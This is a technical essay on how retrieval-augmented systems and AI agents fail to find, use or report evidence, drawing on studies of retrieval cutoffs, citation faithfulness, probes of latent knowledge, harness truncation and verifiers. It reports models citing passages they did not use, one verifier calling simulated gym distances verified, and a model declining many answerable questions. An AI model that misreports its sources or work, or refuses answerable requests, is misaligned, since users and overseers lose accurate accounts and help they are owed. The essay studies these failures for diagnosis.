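| In the prompt but ignored | The letter, then an answer that contradicts it | Whether the model registered the allergy |
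| Used but not stated | The letter, then an answer that fits it | Whether the allergy was the reason |

The log has to include the passages the harness discarded. If it holds only the prompts, the first two failures look identical, and an investigator has to search the patient's file herself to find out that the letter exists.

### Failing to find and failing to use

When a RAG system gives a wrong answer, the retriever may have failed to supply the information, or the model may have failed to use it. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated these failures by checking whether the context in the prompt was sufficient, meaning that some plausible answer to the question follows from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that he took the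 train from Paris to Marseille. This definition is practical because applying it doesn't require knowing the right answer, but a context that supports a false answer also counts as sufficient.

People labelled 115 difficult questions in this way and found the context sufficient for 63 of them. The models' results, in percent, were:

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
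|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Even with sufficient passages, each model failed on at least one question in seven, either by declining or by answering wrongly. The sample is small enough that Claude's 3.2% is only two questions. For larger sets, Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge sufficiency, after its judgments had matched the human labels 93% of the time. On Musique, whose questions each require combining two to four facts, Gemini answered 83.4% correctly when the context was sufficient and 49.5% when it was not.

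That second figure shows that a right answer doesn't guarantee that the retriever found the information needed. Joren and colleagues think that these answers mostly came from the models' training, though some were lucky guesses and in others the passages filled a gap in what the model had learned. Wrong answers are ambiguous too, because the source sometimes contradicted the answer key, and in many cases the researchers could not tell what had gone wrong.

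These models date from 2024. In newer studies, the proportions vary widely by system. *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026) sorted 200 wrong answers from a system called ThreadRAG. In 149 of them, the first search had returned no document with the needed evidence, and the model's own errors caused another 42. In *FAIR-RAG* (2025), which also sampled 200 errors, 32.5% were due to retrieval and 31.0% to a model that answered badly despite having the right evidence. Most of the rest came from the logic connecting the components.

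Search agents run many searches and choose what to open, so they can fail either by not finding the evidence or by not using it well. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on questions that need long searches. It got 14.58% right with a retriever that matches words and 93.49% when the researchers gave it all the relevant documents, so most of its errors came from not finding the evidence. *Question's Gambit* (2026) traced 79 wrong answers by an agent running on GPT-5.5. The searches failed to bring up a relevant document in only three cases. In 53, a relevant document appeared in the results but the agent neither opened nor cited it. In the other 23, the agent opened or cited one and still got the answer wrong.

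For such an agent, the model's own choices partly replace the cutoff at rank *k*. *VisDocAgentBench* (2026) describes a failed run by GPT-5.6 Sol in which the last search listed two needed pages at ranks 25 and 34. The agent opened neither, apparently because it had settled on a different document as the likely source. A reader can see from a log that the agent skipped those pages, but its reasons are harder to recover than a fixed rule that stops at rank five.

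The hospital could raise *k* to ten so that the letter ranked eighth reaches the prompt. But in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), longer lists put the right evidence into the prompt more often, while answer quality peaked at a moderate length and then fell. The model would probably ignore some of the relevant letters that a higher *k* added.

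A model can also ignore evidence by declining to answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 declined about 26% of questions for which it had enough information, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most troubling failures occur when a model gives an answer despite having read evidence that refutes it. *DRNOISE* (2026) gives an example from GPT-5.4, in a test that mixes misleading documents with good ones. The model's searches had returned records that ruled out a supplier called Rook Machining and were enough to identify the right one, yet it answered "Rook Machining". The researchers chose this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

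### Citations to passages the model did not use

RAG systems usually cite passages, and a reader may take these citations as a record of where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also had a causal effect on the statement. A model asked for the capital of Germany may write "Berlin" from memory, then look for a passage that mentions Berlin and cite it. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and the researchers call this post-rationalisation.

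To detect it, they ran Command R+, which Cohere trained for RAG, on real search questions. They copied a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a passage that did not support the statement, and ran the model again. The model cited that passage for the statement in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when the model had received it but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

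Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, also ran the same passages without the planted phrase, a control that this experiment lacked. The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites elsewhere. If any citation of such a passage counts, the rate is 100% without the phrase and 79% to 90% with it, so the phrase did not raise the rate. For passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero, and Qwen2.5-7B moved its citation to the planted passage for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two question sets based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on web text. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan appended four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead.

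Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better. This isn't surprising, since none of those rewards depended on whether the citation was faithful. The experiment could only have detected a change of about seven percentage points or more, so a smaller improvement is still possible.

The name given to this behaviour implies more than the planting test shows. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the planted passage now does contain the words of the claim, so a model that cites it may be following an instruction to cite passages. A citation that moves also does not show that the answer came from memory, because the model may have learned who played the Joker from the Ledger article and then chosen the citation by a separate, cruder process. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for such a process by changing activations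 inside a model and observing the effect on its citations. They argue that whether a citation is faithful cannot be determined from the model's input and output text.

### Removing or altering a passage

The hospital's engineer can test more directly whether a passage mattered by rerunning the system without it, as she did with the facts about the two drugs. If she deletes the allergy letter from the prompt and the answer changes from the other antibiotic to co-trimoxazole, the letter made the difference, even though the original answer never mentioned it. She can learn this without asking the model for its reasons.

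If the answer stays the same, she has learned less, because another passage may record the same allergy or the model may remember it from training. In either case, the answer could stay the same even if the model had relied on the deleted passage. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, found that deletion was a weak guide to whether a claim came from the passages or from memory. On Qwen2.5-7B, a published method that deletes many combinations of text did no better than chance at telling the two apart.

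Abbas and colleagues therefore altered the passages. They looked for a value, usually a year, that appeared both in the answer and in the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that gives the false value has taken it from the passages, and one that repeats the original has used its memory. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967. When they gave 1866 for the start of the Seljuk Empire, it answered 1037, the true date, but cited the altered passages as its source.

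Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of claims that came from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest, which has about 15 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B reached 15.7%. All of these models are small by current standards, and nobody has run this test on a frontier model, partly because the companies do not release the probabilities that other parts of the study need. The four larger models cited a source for between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim could not distinguish the two kinds of claim.

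The size of these figures depends on details of the alteration:

- **How false the new value is.** With Qwen2.5-7B, the share from memory was 4.6% when the new year was two to five years off, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date may be using good judgement, and may have relied on the original passage when the date in it was reasonable.
- **Whether the old value survives somewhere.** The first version of the experiment altered the text of passages but not their titles. A model could still read the year in a heading like "2016 Summer Olympics", and this roughly doubled the measured rates.
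- **Whether the model notices.** In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave the false value and also objected that the source looked wrong.

The effect of altering a passage is harder to interpret when the system searches in several steps. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) points out that a document that doesn't contain the answer may still supply the search term that finds it. If the engineer deletes such a document, the later searches change too, so the two runs differ by more than that document. She would have to rerun the whole search to measure the document's total effect, or hold the later results fixed to measure its effect on the final step.

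Every version of the test measures how a passage affected the output. The iPhone example suggests that this is separate from whether the model knew the answer. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages. When given passages altered to be false, it followed them for 191 of those claims. The log of such a run looks normal because the answer matches its source, but the model could have given a better answer without the retriever.

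A RAG system can have latent knowledge even when every passage it retrieves is readable. If it retrieves an outdated hospital guideline that describes a dangerous drug as safe, the model might repeat that claim despite having learned of the danger in training. An engineer can sometimes elicit that knowledge just by asking the question again without the guideline, but then has to decide which of the two answers to believe.

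### Registered and set aside

Deleting the letter helps much less when the letter didn't affect the model's answer. As in the case of the two drugs, the answer stays the same whether or not the model's activations represented the danger. The model may never have connected "sulfonamide" with co-trimoxazole, or its activations may have represented the danger to this patient but a later step gave that no weight.

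Some experiments suggest that the second explanation is sometimes correct. They use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) gave models long lists of paired items and asked for the partner of one item. A probe on the best layer could almost always locate the right pair, including when the model answered wrongly or claimed the pair was not in the list. In one setting in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe identified the correct value in 73.9% of the trials where the model had given a wrong one, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

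But a probe's success doesn't always show hidden knowledge. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, for ordinary written answers, ten simple features of the visible text did as well as probes of the activations or better. The researchers then built a task about an ant walking on a grid, in which the wording of a proposed answer gave no clue to whether it was correct. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the preference visible in the model's output scored 0.59, where chance is 0.5. On paths too long for the model to follow silently, both were close to chance. So there was some hidden knowledge, but less than a careless comparison would have suggested.

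When the engineer trains a probe on the hospital's model, she has one advantage over ARC's builder. She can read the letter and correctly label whether the patient has the allergy, whereas nobody could reliably label the SmartVault's hardest cases. But she has no labels for whether the model took the allergy into account. The letter is in the prompt, so its text is bound to leave some trace in the activations, and a probe that outputs "allergic" may be detecting that trace rather than anything the model concluded. She could look for better evidence by changing the activations that the probe reads and checking whether the recommendation changes.

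The doctor can treat her patient without knowing whether the model made the connection, because the letter settles whether he can take the drug, but the engineer needs to know in order to choose a repair. If the model never made the connection, she can add a passage explaining that co-trimoxazole contains a sulfonamide. If it made the connection and set it aside, that passage may change nothing, and she has to worry about what else the model sets aside, including conclusions that no document in the file contains.

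## A harness that cut the evidence before the model saw it

When the hospital's retriever ranks the allergy letter too low, the answering model still receives the other passages whole. A harness can also cut text from the middle or end of a single result, so that a model calls a tool for a list and gets back a partial list that looks complete. If the harness writes its log from the text it sent to the model, the log lacks the removed text too.

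*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) measured this kind of loss in an agent that diagnoses faults on Linux machines. The agent works from a kernel trace, a recording of events in the core of the operating system. The researchers caused the faults themselves, for instance by limiting one service's processor time, so they knew the correct diagnosis. The agent had to identify the source of the fault, often a container, which is a program packaged to run in isolation from others.

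### Five boundaries between a tool and the verdict

The harness splits each diagnosis among several workers, model runs that call tools and hand their findings to whatever writes the final verdict. Sehgal and colleagues distinguish what a tool produces, which is everything it returns, from what the harness delivers, which is the text that reaches the model. They count five boundaries at which the harness decides what goes further:

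| Boundary | What the harness does there | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result to model | Turns the result into text and shortens it | It cut 34% of results in 720 runs |
| Model input to work | Limits each worker's tool-calling turns | 51% of 554 workers stopped at exactly the limit |
| Work to retained history | Drops older turns | Raising the allowance from 80,000 to 150,000 characters took one run from 303,000 tokens to 545,000 |
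| Retained history to verdict | Leaves it to each worker to hand on findings | 98 of the same 554 workers handed on nothing |
| One run to the next | Carries nothing over | A deliberate choice, to keep runs independent |

The harness destroys existing information only when it delivers tool results and when workers hand over their findings. The turn limit prevents some work from being done, and a longer history makes a run more expensive. These figures come from different sets of runs, and they measure how often each boundary failed, not whether the failure changed the verdict.

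### Why a cut at a fixed length removes whole fields

The tools return JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. The fields always came in the same order, and the harness kept only the first 6,000 characters.

Suppose a hospital tool returned a patient's record in this way, with visits listed first and allergies last. Both lists would fit if the patient had few visits, but hundreds of visits would fill the 6,000 characters and the model would receive no allergies. The limit cuts text by its position, regardless of its importance, so the longest records would lose the most.

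In the 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, and every cut left invalid JSON. For 742 of the calls with cut results, Sehgal and colleagues checked whether two neighbouring lists reached the model. The earlier list did in 99.3% of the calls, and the later one, a list of containers, did in 4.7%. The harness had space to spare, since the largest prompt in any run was about 23,000 tokens, or 5.75% of what the model could take.

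A fault that starts a new process during the recording shows up in the earlier list, but a fault in a container that was already running shows up only in the later one. The agent named the right culprit in 40 to 55 of 60 runs when the fault started a new process, and in 0 to 24 of 60 when the fault was in a container already running.

The cut could explain this gap, but the same gap would appear if containers that were already running were simply harder to diagnose from a kernel trace, as the researchers had previously believed. When they repaired the cut, they also gave the agent two new analysis tools, so a later gain in accuracy could have come from the tools.

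They could at least determine what the cut did to the data, because their transcripts stored both the full result of every call and the text sent to the model. Without running a model, they put 864 stored results from 31 runs through the original cut and through a repaired one that drops whole rows. The original cut broke every result over the limit, and the repaired one broke none. The original broke half of the process listings but only 1% of small summaries. It broke just 2.5% of calls overall, so an engineer who checked a few at random would probably have found nothing wrong.

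### Putting the cut back on purpose

To find out whether the cut also changed verdicts, Sehgal and colleagues took the repaired harness and put its old defects back one at a time, with the same agent, model, tools and task. They wrote down their predictions beforehand. The main comparison uses five recordings in which the culprit started partway through, with three runs on each for most configurations. The figures other than accuracy are medians per run:

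| Configuration | Correct | Tool calls | Results cut | Computations | Yield | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 0.61 | 567,000 |
| Cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 0.34 | 5% more |
| Cut, fields in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 0.31 | 14% more |
| Reverse order, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 0.61 | 12% fewer |

Yield is the number of findings the agent recorded divided by the number of computations it ran. The cut removed 40% of the agent's tool results, but the agent still named the culprit every time. It recorded 11 findings both with and without the cut, but needed nearly twice as many computations with it, so its yield fell by nearly half.

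Sehgal and colleagues meant the reversed order to be the decisive test. The culprit's list normally came early and survived the cut. Reversing the order put it last, where the cut should delete it, so they predicted that accuracy would fall. In the transcripts, the culprit was missing from every listing the model received, but the agent still named it in all 15 runs. The culprit was the busiest process in the trace, with 14.0% of all kernel events, so it appeared in the top rows of every table the agent sorted, and those rows survive a cut. Reversing the order without cutting anything didn't change accuracy or yield, so the new order alone doesn't explain the result.

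Sehgal and colleagues replaced their prediction with a narrower rule: a cut harms accuracy only where the agent has no other way to reach the answer, and it makes the agent do extra work before it causes errors. The rule fits the data well, but they formed it after seeing the results. These recordings also could not test the more worrying part, the harm to accuracy, because that would require a culprit that appears in only one field.

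They also had to replace their first scorer, which gave credit if the agent mentioned the culprit anywhere. In one configuration, it scored 14 of 15 runs as correct, but the agent had given the culprit as its answer in only 2. A passing mention is weak evidence of knowledge, since an agent that lists every suspect will mention the culprit.

### A quiet culprit

A recording from a real deployment of 21 containers comes closer to the missing test. The culprit was one of five Java containers that each produced about 1.4% of kernel events, and it was already running when the recording began. The listing was 33,370 characters long, more than five times the limit. After the original cut, the model received 30 of the 118 records in the earlier list and none of the 128 in the later list, which held the evidence.

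Three earlier attempts to show that a cut could destroy accuracy failed because the repaired agent did not work well enough to serve as a comparison. After the researchers gave the workers more turns and stopped results from breaking off mid-record, the repaired agent named the right service in 3 of 6 runs, compared with 0 of 5 when the cut was in place.

The revised rule predicts this result, but the evidence is weak. If the cut made no difference and the three successes were spread at random among the eleven runs, all three would come from the repaired agent about one time in eight. All eleven runs also used the same recording. The repaired agent's three failures had causes unrelated to lost data, so giving the model the evidence was not enough to get the right answer reliably.

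The study covers one harness, one kind of task and one model, and the researchers wrote the harness themselves. Nobody has shown that the cut caused the large accuracy gap in the 720 runs. But the harness certainly deleted evidence, since anyone with the stored results can reproduce the deletion without a model.

### How other harnesses shorten results

Sehgal and colleagues read the code of seven frameworks that developers use to build agents. When langchain-core cuts a tool's output, it keeps only the first 500 characters, while smolagents deletes the middle of any output over 20,000 characters. Three of the seven don't cut tool output at all, so the limit becomes the model's context window.

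Such cuts may be uncommon in practice. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) found markers of a cut in 518 of 56,164 tool results from coding agents, or 0.92%. In 468 cases the marker also explained how to get the rest, for instance by searching for something narrower, and the agent's next step was a narrower request 76.9% of the time. After the 50 markers that gave no such instructions, it did so 44.0% of the time. That sample is small, and the two kinds of marker were not assigned at random, but it is plausible that a model recovers more of the missing text when it is told that text is missing and how to get it.

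A harness can also save the full output and let the model read it piece by piece. Pydantic's *tool output limits* calls this a spill and contrasts it with truncation and summary, which keep no copy, so the model has to run the tool again. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) found a drawback to saving the output when it tested agents that run a chemistry simulator whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters. Agents that had to look things up in a saved report computed the right value about as often as agents that received the output directly, but they gave that value as their answer less often.

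### What the model could have told an investigator

For the busy culprit, the model learned the answer by another route and reported it, so there is nothing left to elicit. The quiet culprit is harder to classify. The uncut listing contained evidence about the throttled service but did not name the culprit, and half the repaired runs failed even with that evidence. By the test of use, the system with the cut did not know about the evidence in the deleted records, because those records could not affect anything the model did.

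The model has no information about those records to elicit, just as it had none about the letter that the retriever never returned. If asked whether any container that had been running from the start looked throttled, a direct translator would report that the model had no sign of one. An engineer who took that as proof of a healthy system would be wrong, even though neither the model nor the reporter had concealed anything.

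The same mistake can happen between components. The 98 workers that reported nothing appeared to have found nothing. Some may have looked and found nothing, but others may have reached a result without reporting it, or run out of turns before reaching one. A simple tool that returns nothing can also mislead a model.

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a tool that lets a model run commands. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.tool*, the tool returns an empty string if no output arrives within a set time, 30 seconds by default. If the hospital's agent used it to search a large archive for "sulfonamide", a slow search would look the same as a search with no matches. Inspect also used to read some truncated logs as empty, but UK AISI recently changed it to raise an error instead. Designers can avoid the ambiguity by making every component return a status,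 such as "finished, no matches" or "stopped early", along with its findings.

### Recording both sides

Sehgal and colleagues write that "a loss on the way into the log cannot be found in the log." Arjmandi (2026) gives an example in *Harness or Model?*. He had compared harnesses for coding agents and, in a small additional experiment, lowered the limit on tool output from 100,000 bytes to 30,000. Costs barely changed, and the first version of his paper concluded that the limit did not explain the difference between harnesses.

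He later withdrew that conclusion, partly because his archive kept only a preview of each tool result, at most 2,000 characters. None of the nearly 8,000 results he checked was longer than that. Nobody can now tell whether any output exceeded 30,000 bytes, so the lower limit may never have applied. He recommends logging, for every call, the length of the raw output and whether the harness shortened it.

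To learn what the model missed, an investigator needs, at minimum, both the text the tool produced and the text the harness delivered to the model. She also needs both versions at every later boundary, such as what the worker had found and what it handed on. If she has only the delivered text, she cannot distinguish a tool that found nothing from a harness that deleted the finding. She may also blame the model for ignoring evidence it never received if she sees only what the tool produced.

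Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents*, keep such a record inside the harness. Their monitor stores the inputs and outputs of selected functions and links them to the agent's transcript. They used both records to find and repair weaknesses in a harness without changing the model. On 100 difficult command-line tasks, the pass rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 56.75% to 64.00%. When they repeated the process without the internal record, the pass rate was 7 points lower, close to the starting rate. However, they had also removed a handbook that links the harness's code to its behaviour, so the missing record may explain only part of the difference.

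Keeping full logs takes less disk space than it may seem. The uncut listing of 33,370 characters is about the size of a long article. Logging model requests takes more care, because a harness typically resends the whole conversation at every turn. In the coding runs that Kumar and Pandey studied, at least 98% of the input could come from a cache of text the model had already processed. A log can avoid nearly all of that repetition by storing each message once and referring back to it.

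If the harness cuts results by a fixed rule, it doesn't need to store two full copies, because the full result and the position of the cut are enough to reconstruct what the model received. Inspect's log has a field for this, which records how many bytes a result had before and after truncation, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*. The same log shortens the output of commands run in the test environment to 100 lines, so a log that records truncation can still be incomplete.

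*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a smaller record, which contains a short preview of the model's input and a hash (a fingerprint computed from the full text). An engineer can use the hash to check whether a reconstructed text is exactly what the model received, but can't recover a lost text from it.

Privacy is probably the harder problem for a hospital. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a specification for software monitoring, leaves message recording off by default and warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. A log of all tool output would be even more sensitive because it would include whatever the harness withheld from the model, perhaps to protect a patient. The hospital would have to decide who may read the log and how long to keep it.

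An engineer who doesn't trust the harness to log itself can record from outside it. *AgentSight* (2025) captures an agent's network traffic and its requests to the operating system, where the harness's code cannot shorten the record. But a result that one function in the harness passes to another may never pass through the network or the operating system. And if a tool asks a database for only the first hundred rows, the remaining rows never reach the harness, so neither the harness's log nor the outside one will contain them. The logs can show how many rows are missing only if the tool also reports the total.

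## A verifier that can recognise the right answer

A model cannot report a record that its harness deleted. An AI system may also write the right answer, score it, and then discard it. Suppose the doctor asks what dose of an antibiotic suits a patient with weak kidneys. A model drafts 100 answers, choosing its words with some randomness so that the drafts differ. A verifier scores each draft, and the harness sends the doctor only the highest-scoring one.

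If each draft has a 5% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the 100 is right is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994,

or 99.4%. The 5% has to apply to this particular question, though. A model that always gets one question in twenty right and always gets the rest wrong is also right 5% of the time, but drawing more samples from it would not help.

On average, five of the 100 drafts are right, so a harness that picked one at random would send the doctor a right answer 5% of the time. Suppose instead that the harness picks at random from the drafts a verifier accepts, and that the verifier accepts 90% of right drafts and 10% of wrong ones. It would accept about 4.5 right drafts and 9.5 wrong ones, so the doctor would get a right answer only about a third of the time. To raise that to 80%, the verifier would have to accept only about 1% of wrong drafts while still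 accepting 90% of right ones.

The system knows the right dose only if some part of it treats that dose differently from the wrong ones. Having the right dose in one of the 99 discarded drafts isn't enough. A program that printed every dose from 1 to 1,000 milligrams would print the right one for nearly every patient, and 100 coin tosses would almost certainly include the right answer to any yes-or-no question.

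### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition. Take a question, a set of right answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and a method *S* that uses the model to score each answer. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to *S*, is

*K* = (pairs in which *S* scores the right answer higher) ÷ (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

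If *K* is 1, the model knows the fact perfectly by that method. A system can have a *K* very close to 1 and still fail. Five right drafts and 95 wrong ones make 475 pairs. If the verifier gives one wrong draft the top score but ranks all the others correctly, it gets 470 of the 475 pairs right, or 98.9%, and the doctor still reads the wrong dose.

The definition also lets us compare what a model shows with what its activations contain. An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to words, while an internal score can also use its activations. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external one.

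They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and had another model mark them against a reference answer, which they added to the list if it was missing. Their internal score came from a probe that they had trained on other questions. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

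| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

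The probe beat the best external score for every model and every kind of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it. A log of such a run would not help an investigator, because a verifier can only score the answers it is given and the right one is not among them.

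Using the probe to choose among the samples raised accuracy slightly, to 23.7%, from 21.2% when the model wrote the most likely next word at each step. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3%. Gekhman and colleagues point out that some of the remaining gap may come from lucky guesses that the model had no way of recognising as correct.

I would be careful about saying that the model itself knew who made the bus.

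A sceptic could make that reply because the probe is an extra component that learned from labelled answers. The ordinary model doesn't have to use the ranking that the probe extracts, so the ranking might fail the test of use.

Some apparently hidden knowledge can also be recovered without a probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* includes an experiment in which a verifier with 0.6 billion parameters judged whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the verifier answered "yes" every time. Even so, when a valid conclusion was paired with an invalid one, the margin by which "yes" outscored "no" was larger for the valid conclusion in 88.7% of pairs. A probe scored the valid conclusion higher in 96.4%. The verifier's threshold for answering "yes" was too low, and raising it increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters,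 the probe's advantage over the margin almost disappeared.

Gekhman and colleagues compared rankings, which don't depend on a threshold, so a misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap they found. But a threshold can be misplaced in a harness, which is a good reason to log the verifier's numerical score and not just whether it accepted the answer. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first with a score of 0.465, so a rule that rejected everything below 0.5 would have rejected all six answers.

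### The gap between generating and selecting

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, measured how often a system writes a right answer and then fails to choose it. Their generation-verification gap is the share of questions with at least one right answer among the samples, minus the share for which the system returns a right answer. They drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, and compared ways of choosing among them. Several of these used reward models, which developers train to score answers, usually from human preferences. The results, in percent, include a set of mathematics problems and a set of difficult science questions:

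| Way of choosing | MATH500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0 | 42.9 |
| Most common answer | 83.0 | 47.4 |
| One top-ranked reward model | 78.2 | 49.7 |
| Average of ten reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 |
| At least one right answer present | 98.6 | 81.0 |

With the single reward model, the gap on the science questions was 31.3 percentage points. On both sets, the average of ten did worse than taking the first answer. GPQA questions have four options, so 100 random guesses would almost always include the right one, and the last row therefore does not measure what Llama knew.

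Weaver, the researchers' own method, combines 33 verifiers and gives more weight to the accurate ones. It has to estimate their accuracy with very few labelled answers, so it looks at how often they agree. Suppose that two verifiers make their mistakes independently. Then the chance that both accept an answer is

P(both accept) = *a*₁*a*₂*p* + *b*₁*b*₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of answers that are right, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the verifiers' chances of accepting a right answer, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are their chances of accepting a wrong one. Weaver can count how often both accept, and it estimates *p* from a small labelled sample. One such equation has too many unknowns, but with many pairs of verifiers it can find the accuracies that fit best. This cut the gap on the science questions to 8.9 points, so much of what had looked like an inability to recognise right answers was due to a poor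 way of combining verdicts.

Choosing the most common answer needs no verifier, but it can discard a right answer that few drafts contain. The same thing happens when models discuss a case. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, had a language model audit 14,400 medical cases that groups of models had discussed. In 5.11% of the cases, an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view. The auditor flagged problems somewhat more readily than medical experts did, so the true figure may be lower. An investigator with the log could read the minority view in plain words, but she would need to know which view was right.

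### Errors flagged and passed on

A verifier can also give the right verdict without changing the outcome. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

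An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and no response fully removed the error. Typically, the system changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it. The study included only failed runs, so it can't show how often a warning prevents a failure. A language model did the annotation. In 59% of 88 runs, it placed the original error within one step of the mistake that human labellers had marked as decisive. Wang and colleagues have no such comparison for its other judgements, such as whether an agent acknowledged the evidence. The gym example is at least easy to check, because the verifier's remark is in the log.

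Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a firmer standard of correctness in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, which studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands and check their own work. They ran the official tests on a reconstruction of each agent's first complete solution to find out whether it was right when the agent checked it. When an agent's checks indicated an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the agents repaired only 49.36% of the errors they had correctly detected. They may have tried and failed to repair many of the rest, rather than ignoring the warning.

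A system can even reach the right conclusion and then decide against it. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) describes a bias towards approval, in which a system correctly finds that a case does not meet the criteria but approves it anyway.

In these cases the warning is in readable text, so finding it doesn't require decoding a network. The hospital's harness could hold back any answer with an unresolved objection, or show the objection to the doctor. ChemEAGLE, a system that reads chemical reactions from published diagrams, does something similar. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (Chen, Leung et al., 2025) reports that 18% of the reactions it extracted were wrong. The system still outputs doubtful reactions, but it gives each reaction an estimated probability of being correct, and 89% of the wrong ones had a medium or low score. Chemists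 checked only the reactions with medium or low scores, 35% of the total, and raised the accuracy of the whole output to 96.6%.

### What a score leaves out

Suppose the hospital's log shows that the draft with the right dose scored 0.31 and the draft the doctor read scored 0.74. An engineer can see that the verifier rejected the right answer, but not why. The verifier may have misread the kidney results or applied the usual dose for healthy adults. It may have marked the draft down for being short or for expressing uncertainty. Unless the verifier writes out its reasons, they may exist only in its activations. Even a written explanation may not match the calculation that produced the score.

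The reason matters because each fault needs a different repair. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) makes a similar point about coding agents. It considers an agent that learns only that verification failed, and concludes that extra attempts are an inefficient substitute for an explanation of the fault.

The engineer can look for the reason by changing what the verifier reads. She could rewrite the rejected draft in a more confident tone, keep the dose the same, and score it again. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) reports a similar experiment on a research system used by an institute in New York. The system's tools worked correctly, but the text they printed left out facts such as the limits of a search. In one test, verifiers accepted wrong answers 90 times out of 90 when these facts were missing and rejected them 90 times out of 90 when the text stated them, so the cause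 of the bad verdicts was in input that anyone could have read.

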